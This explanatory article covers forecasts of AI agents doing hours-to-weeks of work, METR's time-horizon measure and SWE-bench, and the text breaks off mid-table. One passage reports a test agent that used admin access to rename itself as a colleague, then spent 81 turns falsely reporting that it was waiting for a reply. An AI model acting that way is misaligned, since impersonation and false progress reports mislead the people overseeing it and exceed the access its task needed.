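# Forecasts of AI agents that work for hours to weeks, and how they have fared since 2024

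## What it means for an AI agent to do a week of work

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, set up to act in repeated steps. It calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call until it completes or abandons the task. In 2024, several forecasters predicted that agents would soon take on work that occupies a person for hours, days or weeks. They also predicted that agents would operate computers and other devices, and that many copies of an agent would run at once, working faster than people.

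Checking those predictions requires knowing what "a week of work" means. The phrase commonly refers either to work that would take a skilled person a week or to a machine running for seven days. An agent may finish the first kind of work in an afternoon, and it may also run for seven days without producing anything useful.

### The loop

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) contrasts a chat assistant, which gives advice for the user to carry out, with a coding agent, which can open the project itself, change the files, run the tests and try again.

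*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents work in much the same way. The software around the model assembles a prompt, which contains instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model responds with either a message for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software runs the tool call, adds the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the loop ends.

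Because the prompt grows with every step, a long job eventually fills the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can process at once. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, a process called compaction. This lets Codex continue tasks that would otherwise exceed the context window, but important information may be lost.

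The software around the model, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses the word "agent" only for systems in which the model directs its own steps. It calls a system a "workflow" if fixed code sets the order of the steps. Agents suit jobs whose number of steps can't be predicted, but they cost more and their errors compound. Developers therefore often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

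An agent's score depends on both its model and its scaffold, and changing the scaffold can change the score a good deal. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on the same questions from GAIA, a test that requires web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of scaffold moved accuracy on the harder of two levels by 28 percentage points, excluding runs spoiled by a software defect. Counting those runs as failures cuts the gap to 14 points, and for GPT-5.5 it was only 6. The simplest scaffold also had a somewhat different set of tools, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of how each scaffold organised the work. Still, the results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.

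### Testing and training

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the record of an attempt from its outcome. An agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Code is usually checked with automatic tests. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known benchmarks, gives an agent reported problems from popular Python projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking any others. Terminal-Bench covers whole technical jobs, such as building the Linux kernel from source code.

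Automatic scoring can understate or overstate what an agent can do. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench which found that an agent could fail for saving a script in the wrong place when the task had never specified one. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports that a substantial share of SWE-bench successes reflects weak tests or leaked training data. It also finds that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. A failing score on a week-long task, for example, does not show when the attempt went wrong.

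Developers use the same kind of automatic check to train agents. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones, which makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. When a program can verify the answers, as in mathematics and coding, the model can practise on a great many tasks without a human judge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

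METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, pointed out in a note on the limits of its own work that any task a program can grade can also be used to train models. This makes it hard to grade agents automatically without overstating their abilities, because testers have to build more realistic tasks than the ones AI companies build for training.

### Five quantities in one result

Suppose an agent attempts a programming job that would take a skilled person eight hours. It finishes in 40 minutes and succeeds 60% of the time.

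The *task length* is eight hours because a skilled person would need that long, regardless of how long the agent takes. The *running time*, the clock time the agent spends, is 40 minutes. The agent's *speed*, which is the task length divided by the running time, is therefore twelve times a person's. The *success rate* is 60%. The number of *copies* is one, though the owner could start a thousand if the budget allowed.

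Five such jobs, each depending on the one before, would take a person a 40-hour working week. The agent would need three hours and 20 minutes to complete all five. If it has an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each job, its chance of completing the whole sequence is 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

If the same agent runs for seven days and nights on separate eight-hour jobs, it attempts 252 of them and completes about 151, which would take one person some thirty working weeks. Although the agent has run for a week without a pause, no single job it completed was longer than a day's work. If 252 copies start together instead, they complete the same 151 jobs in 40 minutes.

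METR applies this distinction to its own tests. In the FAQ for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it counts a thousand separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. A task that METR counts as long is hard to divide this way. Its example is repairing a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

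Failures also reduce the agent's speed advantage. If the owner recognises a failed attempt at once and starts again, the hypothetical agent needs 67 minutes on average to deliver a working result, and its advantage drops from twelve times to about seven. If a person must spend an hour checking each attempt, the average rises to two hours and 47 minutes, and the advantage falls to less than three times. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people, but that comparison covers only the tasks the agents complete.

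The value of a 60% success rate depends on how the agent is used. Given three attempts, the hypothetical agent has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once and a 22% chance of succeeding all three times. Anthropic recommends using the first figure when one good answer is enough and the second when customers expect the same result every time. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot.

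These calculations treat attempts as independent, which real attempts are not. METR looked at how an agent built on GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again helps only with the mixed group, so an agent that succeeds on average about half the time can still have many tasks it will never complete, however many times it tries.

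The agent's time horizon also depends on the success rate chosen as the threshold. METR's method can estimate the task length at which an agent is predicted to succeed half the time. If the invented job is typical of its length, this agent's time horizon is more than eight hours at that threshold, but less than eight hours at a threshold of 80%.

### Why no single count will do

Human time is not the only measure of a task's length. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions or actions it requires in sequence. But Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that no step count can define a long task.

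An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It had administrator access to the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, of which only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent.

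A long log can be a sign that the agent had trouble. Wang and colleagues separate the steps a task requires from the steps a run takes, because repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. Token counts are no better than log length as a measure. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens even though the decisions are simple. RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, instead limits clock time to eight hours.

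One proposal is to call a task long when its outcome depends on keeping track of earlier results, respecting dependencies or recovering from errors over many interactions. That seems right as a description, but it doesn't give the number a forecast needs. The time a person needs for the task does, and it stays the same when the agent changes, but it depends on who the person is. METR mostly times skilled professionals who are new to the project, so its two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knows the code well might need much less.

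An agent's running time makes a better headline than the time people would need for the same work, but it is much weaker evidence of what the agent can do. Fortune (2026) wrote in January that the time models could "stay on task" had stretched from seconds to minutes to hours, and now to a week in an experiment at the coding company Cursor. Cursor had set hundreds of agents to build a web browser, and they ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. These figures measure running time, the number of agents and output, but not how long people would have needed or how likely a second attempt would be to go as well.

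An agent's running time can even be a setting. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a mode in which Codex keeps working and creating its own follow-up tasks until someone puts it "to sleep". A long run may also achieve very little. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent with a bank account, a computer and a live phone app spent 24 hours trying to grow the business. It made 1,129 tool calls, used 320.7 million prompt tokens and brought in no new revenue.

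One project from September 2026 shows how nearly all the quantities can differ. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check line by line in 2024, and he expected the work to take ten years. Anthropic's Claude finished such a translation in 11 days, with dozens of agents working in parallel, according to 张 (2026), *AI仅用11天完成费马大定理形式化证明，数学证明进入机器验证时代？*, in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The headline of Udinmwen (2026) gives the size of the result: *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code*.

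The ratio of ten years to 11 days, about 330, does not measure an agent's speed, because dozens of agents shared the work and the ten years were one expert's estimate for a project, not a measured time. A single success also does not give a success rate. The length of the task in METR's sense is unclear too, since the agents proved some 30,000 smaller results along the way. They could work on many of these in parallel, but the results had to fit together in the end, so the project falls somewhere between one enormous task and thousands of modest ones.

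### Matching forecasts to quantities

Forecasts about agents mix these quantities, and a result can test only the part of a forecast that it measures. METR's extrapolation is that agents will reach tasks of one working month, or 167 hours, by 2030. METR also suggests that automating much of AI research may require a horizon of tens of hours, a suggestion that *The "Length" of "Horizons"* discusses. Both claims concern task length at a 50% success rate, so running a swarm of agents for a week does not directly test either.

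| What the forecast promises | Quantity | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do tasks that take people days or weeks | Task length, at a stated success rate | Results on tasks with known human times |
| Agents work for days without help | Running time and success rate | Long runs whose results someone has checked |
| Agents operate computers and other devices | Success rate on that kind of task | Tests with screens or machines, not only with code |
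| Companies run very many agents at once | Copies | Numbers in simultaneous use, and how well the work divides |
| Agents work many times faster than people | Speed | Clock time on the same task, including failures and checking |
| Agents take over whole jobs | Success rate, close to 100% for some duties | Results from real workplaces |

The bolder forecasts combine several predictions: there will be a great many copies of an agent, each will do week-long tasks, and each will work faster than a person. Some of these could come true without the others. The chatbots of 2023 already ran in many copies and wrote faster than anyone can type, so evidence about copies and speed does little to support such a forecast unless the copies also finish long tasks.

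## What was forecast by the end of 2024

The best-known forecasts of long-running agents date from 2024, but the researchers Ajeya Cotra and Richard Ngo had already described AI in terms of task length. Cotra used it to estimate what it would cost to train an AI that could transform the economy, and Ngo used it to express how general an AI is.

### Horizon length and t-AGI

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation, and released her report in September 2020. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were still in flux. She wanted to know when someone could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, calculates the arithmetic operations that training would take as a product:

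training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second when it works at human speed. N is the number of rounds of experience it needs, which grows with the size of the model. H is the "effective horizon length", or how much experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but could take years for one that learns to run a company.

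Her example is a model that learns a new video game as fast as a person does. She sets H at one hour and assumes a fairly small model, with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). By the formula, training would take about 65 billion hour-long rounds of practice and cost about $200 million. If H were one second, it would cost 1/3,600 as much, or about $56,000.

Cotra called the horizon, H, her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. Her median for the training computation was 10³¹ operations if the horizon was seconds or minutes, 3 × 10³⁴ if it was hours or days, and 10³⁸ if it was closer to a year. Her argument for a long horizon was that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, an ability that evolution took many generations, each lasting months or years, to select for. But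 training on short tasks might also carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although she estimated that a typical game lasted 20 minutes.

Cotra's report pointed to the 2050s, which now looks far too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review by the blogger Scott Alexander, attributes most of the error to her assumption that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was closer to 200%. The horizon lengths had little effect on the date because the high and low guesses roughly cancelled out.

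Cotra's horizon describes how a model learns, not the length of the tasks a finished model can do. The later measure of task length owes more to Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI. In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) objected to treating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, as a binary threshold. He proposed calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The time limit applies to the experts but not to the AI.

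A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about a short text, and a one-hour AGI would have to sit exams and diagnose patients. A one-day AGI would have to develop new apps and review scientific papers. The tasks for a one-month AGI include founding a startup and making scientific discoveries. Ngo stopped at one year, which he thought would cover basically everything, because people can almost always split longer projects into parts.

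This is a much stricter standard than METR's time horizon, which requires success half the time on a particular set of tasks. An agent with a one-day horizon in programming could be far from a one-day AGI. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* recounts that METR nevertheless borrowed from Ngo when it chose one month as a milestone.

In May 2023 Ngo judged that existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being one-hour AGIs. He thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would design, code and distribute whole apps, and would beat anyone at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. He expected the best people to still be better at sticking to a plan over several days. In the comments on his post, he made what he called a "very haphazard" guess that the time span t would grow tenfold every year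 and a half, which put coherent work over several days six or seven years away, around 2029 or 2030. Another commenter expected t to grow slowly at first and then faster and faster.

### The drop-in remote worker

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he said the company fired him for asking outside experts to comment on a safety document, which it saw as a leak. He founded an investment fund for AGI and in June published a 165-page essay series, *Situational Awareness*. His forecast of agents is in the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*.

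The "drop-in remote worker" is an agent that joins a company and learns its ways as a new employee would. It messages colleagues, uses the company's software and independently completes big projects that would take a person weeks. Aschenbrenner called it "strikingly plausible" that models would do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. A few pages later he made the stronger claim that "we are on course for AGI by 2027". He gave no probability for either.

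His first two reasons were that the computing power used for the largest models had grown about threefold a year, and that better algorithms had cut the computing needed for a given result at about the same rate. Over four years, these trends multiply to a factor of 10,000. Aschenbrenner's best guess for the combined gain was higher, at 100,000, with a range of 1,000 to a million. A jump of roughly that size had separated GPT-2, which he compared to a preschooler, from GPT-4, which he compared to a bright high-school student, so he expected another such jump by the end of 2027.

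The third reason matters most for agents. Aschenbrenner thought that models already had more ability than they could use, and he called removing the practical limits on them "unhobbling". GPT-4 had no information about the company it was working for, had only a few tools, could not operate a computer as a person does, and could not think for long. He converted a model's output into human working time by assuming that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. On that scale, the few hundred tokens that GPT-4 could use coherently were worth a few minutes, 100,000 or so were worth a working week, and millions were worth several months. He suggested that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes, which would let them use millions of tokens coherently.

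The conversion shows how much room there was for longer thinking, but not whether the extra thinking would be any good. The business agent used 320 million prompt tokens in a day without earning anything, which is a reason not to treat token counts as months of work. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that after a while a model "goes off the rails or gets stuck".

Aschenbrenner was especially concerned that developers were running out of text to train on. Meta's Llama 3 had used more than 15 trillion tokens, and a large public crawl of the internet contained about 30 trillion without duplicates. Repeating text helps only up to a point. He saw "a very real chance things stall out" for lack of data, though he guessed that the AI companies would solve the problem. He also allowed that unhobbling might disappoint and leave the world with expert chatbots, that robotics might take longer, and that laws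 or social choices might slow adoption in fields such as medicine. If the growth in spending didn't produce AGI within five to ten years, he thought it could be a long way off, because nobody could keep multiplying budgets at that pace.

### Amodei's "powerful AI", clause by clause

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had been a technical adviser on Cotra's report. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do. In it he defined "powerful AI" as a system that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The rest of the definition makes several separate claims about what the system can do with that intelligence.

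Amodei writes that people can give the system tasks that take "hours, days, or weeks to complete", and that it does them on its own as a smart employee would, asking for clarification when it needs to. He doesn't say whether he means the time a person would take or the time the machine takes. The comparison with an employee suggests a person's time. If so, the claim has at least three thresholds, since an agent may manage an afternoon's work and fail at a week's. He doesn't give a success rate either, but a smart employee finishes most tasks, so succeeding half the time would fall short. The claim comes true when agents reliably complete varied tasks that take skilled people a week or more, asking questions if they need to but without a supervisor stepping in to fix the work.

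He also describes the system as having every interface available to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, all better than the most capable humans. An agent that books a flight in a browser would be a small step towards that. The fair test is to give an agent a remote employee's accounts and equipment, with no special connections to the software, and compare its results with those of the best people in the job. In 2024, agents still performed well below ordinary users on tests of computer control.

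The system has no body, but it can control existing "physical tools, robots, or laboratory equipment through a computer". A general model that takes over a laboratory's instruments, runs an experiment and deals with the spills and jams would meet this condition, but a factory robot with purpose-built software that repeats one movement wouldn't. Amodei adds that the system could design robots for itself "in theory", but the forecast doesn't require it to.

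The next condition is that the computers used to train the model can run millions of instances of it. Amodei thought computer clusters would be large enough for this by about 2027. The instances could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. They have to be copies of a model that meets the other conditions, and they have to be able to run at the same time, so counting a chatbot's users doesn't test this. Collaboration has to be tested separately, by whether a large group of agents can finish a project that a single agent could not, or finish it much sooner.

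Finally, each instance would take in information and produce actions at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is the weakest clause as a forecast, because Amodei based the figure on existing systems, which he said in a footnote could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20. If the clause is about reading and writing, it was already true when he wrote it. If it means that agents finish whole jobs that much faster, it would be harder to achieve, since they would have to do a 40-hour week of work in between 24 minutes and four hours.

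Amodei noted that slow software and the physical world might limit how fast the system works. Suppose that four of those 40 hours are spent waiting for tests and machines that can't be sped up. An agent that does the other 36 hours of work at 100 times human speed would still need about four hours and 22 minutes in total, making it only about nine times as fast as a person.

A single system must have all these properties to count as what Amodei called a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The full definition is therefore much harder to meet than any one clause, and progress on the clauses can be very uneven. He kept the wording almost unchanged in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

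He thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", though there were "ways it could take much longer". He gave this as the earliest date, with no probability or central estimate. If powerful AI doesn't appear in 2026, that would count slightly against his judgement but wouldn't refute his claim. He then set timing aside, because the essay is about the five to ten years after such a system arrives. He warned that everything in it "could very easily be wrong".

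### The doubts

Amodei ran a company that sells AI and Aschenbrenner had a fund that invests in it, so both had a stake in the outcome. Amodei himself wrote that AI companies can come off like propagandists when they dwell on the benefits. Both men's interests are a reason to check their arguments, some of which had serious critics.

Aschenbrenner answered the sceptics by listing their failed predictions. In his telling, the AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted in 2022 that not even a "GPT-5000" could reason about physical interactions with the world, and GPT-4 did so a year later. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, named limits after GPT-2 that GPT-3 overcame, and then further limits that GPT-4 overcame. The economist Bryan Caplan bet in January 2023, after an earlier model got a D on his midterm exam, that no AI would get an A on his midterms by 2029, but GPT-4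 got an A two months later.

These forecasts were wrong, but most of them concerned questions that a model answers in one go. An exam takes an hour or two, and everything needed to pass it is on the page or already in the model. The record shows that it was a mistake to bet against progress on such questions, but it is much weaker evidence that the same progress would soon carry over to projects lasting weeks.

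In the discussion of Ngo's proposal, an engineer raised a deeper objection, that tasks which take a person equally long can differ greatly in how hard they are for AI. The engineer had once helped design a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, and after a month or two of puzzling over the device could immediately predict the effect of a change such as a weaker laser. No model could have learned this understanding from the internet, because it hadn't existed anywhere before. The engineer thought AI could soon summarise a 10,000-page book, which might also take a person a month, but that a month of original research on lidar was "forever beyond" language models without new algorithmic breakthroughs.

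If that is right, task length is the wrong thing to forecast, because what a person does during a task matters more than how long it takes. Ngo replied that AI would not master all month-long tasks at once, but would master them closer together in time than one would otherwise expect. He also doubted that the book was such an easy case, since an expert with a month would explore how its ideas connect, and a model would take much longer to match that. They disagreed about how much of long work consists of building up new understanding, and neither had data on it.

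Others doubted how much difference capable agents would make. Amodei credited the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matthew Yglesias with raising the concern that better-than-human intelligence would add very little because real-world data and social factors limit progress, though he didn't think either fully held that view. He rejected the strong version but accepted much of the reasoning, since cells take time to grow, clinical trials have legal requirements, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. This objection doesn't contradict the forecasts of agents' abilities, because an agent could do a week's work in an hour and still have to wait a year for trial results.

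### What coding agents could do in 2024

Agents were furthest along in programming, where the usual test was SWE-bench. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected about 90,000 proposed changes to 12 popular Python projects and kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and made at least one failing test pass. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, and the original programmers' fixes changed 33 lines on average, so finding the code to change is a large part of the difficulty.

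The best model in the first results, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. Claude 3 Opus, which came out in 2024, resolved 3.79%. Neither worked as an agent. A search program chose some files, and the model had to write its fix without running any code. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 exactly the files that needed changing, it resolved only 4.8%.

Agents did far better, with the top one resolving 20% of the full set by August 2024, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). On an easier selection of 300 issues, GPT-4's score ranged from 2.7% with an early search-based scaffold to 28.3% with a better one. This tenfold difference came from the software around the model, which is good evidence for what Aschenbrenner called unhobbling. He cited a similar result from METR, where better post-training, together with tools and scaffolds, had raised GPT-4's score on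 a set of agent tasks from 5% to nearly 40%.

The test also made agents look worse than they were. OpenAI had 93 software developers check 1,699 of the issues and ruled out 68% of them because of the developers' objections. For one issue, the hidden test required the exact wording of a warning, which the original programmers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released 500 of the remaining issues as SWE-bench Verified. With the best freely available scaffold, GPT-4o scored 33.2% on this set, up from 16% on the original. The new set contained a larger share of quick fixes, which explains part of the rise, but scores also went up among issues of similar difficulty.

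The developers' estimates of how long each fix would take are the benchmark's most useful data for judging the forecasts. Of the 500 issues, they put 196 at under 15 minutes, 259 at between 15 minutes and an hour, and 45 at more than an hour. They guessed these times rather than measuring them, and assumed an engineer able to find the solution. An agent that solved every issue would have shown that it could do many small repairs, but almost nothing about whether it could do a week-long project. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o could solve a third of the issues. Later scores on the same set are harder to interpret because the tasks had increasingly leaked into training data by 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended a replacement.

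METR's RE-Bench was a closer test of long work. It gave agents and human experts the same machine learning research problems and compared them at different time budgets. According to AI Futures Project's description of METR's experiments, people usually do better on a hard task the longer they work on it, while agents improve up to a point and then level off. More time doesn't help agents with a task they aren't capable of doing. A short comparison therefore makes agents look better relative to people than a longer one would, and its result can't simply be extrapolated to a week of work.

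AI Futures Project attributes the difference to training, much as Cotra had. Developers trained models mainly on predicting the next word and on short problems that a program could grade, because a model can practise these an enormous number of times. Long tasks take too much time to practise that often. Playing a ten-hour video game a billion times, for example, would take ten billion hours.

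## How task length became the measure, March 2025

In 2024, forecasters predicted agents that would do days or weeks of work, but they had few measurements to support this. On 19 March 2025, METR published a measure called the 50% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated this horizon for leading models and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

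METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a blog post announcing the paper of the same title, points out that models beat experts on most exam-style questions yet could not reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant. This puzzle was part of METR's motive, and existing benchmarks did little to explain it. GPT-2 scores zero on a test hard enough for OpenAI's o1, and o1 gets full marks on a test easy enough for GPT-2, so neither test shows how far apart the two are. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans puts both models on one scale.

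The resulting chart became a standard reference for how fast AI is advancing. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the New York Times compared the chart to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire". The paper also says that the chart helped start the campaign to slow AI development.

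### The tasks

Kwa and colleagues needed tasks of every length from seconds to hours, so they combined three sets, 170 tasks in all.

| Task set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps of a programmer's work |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Software, machine learning, cybersecurity, general reasoning |
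| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours each | Open-ended machine learning research |

One SWAA task is to pick out the shell script from four files, which takes a person three seconds. The easiest HCAST tasks involve looking up a fact on Wikipedia, which takes a minute. Finding and fixing an error in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with only a few examples to show the rule, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to write code for a graphics chip so that a program for testing trading strategies runs 30 times faster. In one RE-Bench task, the agent gets a language model with scrambled internals and has to restore as much of the model's performance as it can.

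METR built SWAA last. METR's early results, which used only HCAST and RE-Bench, covered nine models from 2023 and 2024. The horizon doubled about every six months across both years but every three months in 2024 alone, so the estimate was too unstable to forecast from. To extend the record back to 2019, METR needed tasks that GPT-2, released that year, could sometimes do. It wrote 71 very short questions for SWAA without checking how any model did on them, then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

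Most SWAA questions take 2 to 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so there are few tasks in between, and success rates jump at the boundary. The horizons of models that fall in this gap, such as GPT-3.5, are partly estimates from the fitted curve.

HCAST also contains families of similar tasks. An agent that can make a three-by-three crossword can probably make a five-by-five one, so counting both in full would give crosswords too much influence. Each task in a family of n tasks therefore gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

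### Timing the people

METR used more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. For the longer tasks, it hired contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience. They worked in the same software environment as the agents, and METR recorded their screens and voices to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for beating other people's times. METR's own staff answered the SWAA questions in a web app that stopped timing when they chose an answer, because the usual set-up adds several seconds or more.

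METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it successfully. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the length is two hours, while an ordinary average would be two and a half. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted the models' success better than the ordinary average did. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR in January 2026, estimated that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer. METR had no usable human time for 21 HCAST tasks, so its researchers estimated one for each. On RE-Bench, people had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR fixed the length at eight hours and set the pass mark at the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours.

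Using only the successful attempts is the most questionable of these choices. Of 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer, but the average leaves that attempt out. Often fewer than half of the attempts at the longest tasks succeeded, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that those tasks are longer than their ratings and that the models are somewhat more capable than the results suggest.

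METR left out the contractors' failed attempts because it thought its payment scheme had made it worthwhile to guess quickly or give up and go on to the next task. When it calculated a time horizon for the contractors by the method it used for the models, the result was about an hour and a half, even though it paid them for up to eight hours per task. METR considered this figure artificially low because of the payment scheme.

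### Running the agents

The models had the same tools as the people. Most ran in a simple scaffold that carried out one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 struggled with this, so METR gave it a scaffold in which the model proposed six commands, scored each twice and ran the best. GPT-2 could not take in enough text to work in any scaffold. METR gave it zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, which seems reasonable because the far more capable GPT-3 also scored zero on them.

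Each agent attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. On hard tasks, an agent may get most of the way and still fail. With partial credit, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, would have been nearly two hours instead of one. Kwa and colleagues thought the longer figure overstated the model's ability, because on most tasks it is easier to get an average score of 50% than to match human performance on half of the attempts.

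More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what an engineer paid about $144 an hour would have cost for the same task. METR could have spent much more on repeated attempts and still spent less than it would have on an engineer, so the scores may understate what the models could have done in 2025.

### From successes to a horizon

Agents fail more often on tasks that take humans longer. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate across all models and found that the logarithm of human completion time accounted for about 83% of the variation between tasks. On a logarithmic scale, each doubling counts equally, so going from one minute to two matters as much as going from one hour to two.

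This pattern let them borrow a method from exam design. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how able each student is from the same set of answers, but the resulting scores have no natural unit. METR replaced the estimated difficulty with the logarithm of human time, which gives ability in minutes. For each model, it fits a logistic curve:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

S is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so S is one half whatever the value of b. Doubling the task length divides the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 2^b. A fitting program finds the h and b that best match the agent's successes and failures.

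Suppose that two agents both have a 50% horizon of one hour, but b is 1 for the first and 2 for the second.

| Task length | Success with b = 1 | Success with b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 94% | 99.6% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 67% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 6% |
| 8 hours | 11% | 1.5% |

The second agent is more dependable on short tasks and nearly useless on long ones, a difference that the 50% horizon hides completely. To find the 80% horizon, set S to 0.8 and solve for t:

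0.8 = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

1 + (t/h)^b = 1.25

(t/h)^b = 1/4

t = h × 4^(−1/b)

The first agent's 80% horizon is therefore 60 × 1/4, or 15 minutes, and the second's is 60 × 1/2, or 30 minutes.

The first agent closely resembles Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which METR found a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Those horizons imply a b of almost exactly 1. Across all the models, the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a b of about 0.86.

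The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit short and long tasks separately. As a result, an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent improves on long tasks, as METR acknowledged in January 2026. Suppose a new version of the first agent does better on tasks of several hours and no worse on short ones. The fitted curve becomes flatter, and h might rise to 75 minutes while b drops to 0.7. By the formula, the 80% horizon is now about 10 minutes, a third less than before. METR's author called the 80% horizon "kind of an afterthought" and recommended a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to fit one.

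A later correction also suggests that the 80% figure is less robust than the 50% figure. METR fixed a mistake in its fitting procedure in March 2026. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites the figures METR reported that month for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the original tasks, which were about 55 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%. The first is 7% lower than in the original paper, and the second is a third higher. Together, the new figures imply a b of about 1.4, a noticeably steeper curve than the published one.

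### Six years of models

METR plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The paper gives the horizons of the later models, and *AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, gives those of the earlier ones. METR tested similar models in place of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because OpenAI no longer offered the originals.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
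| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
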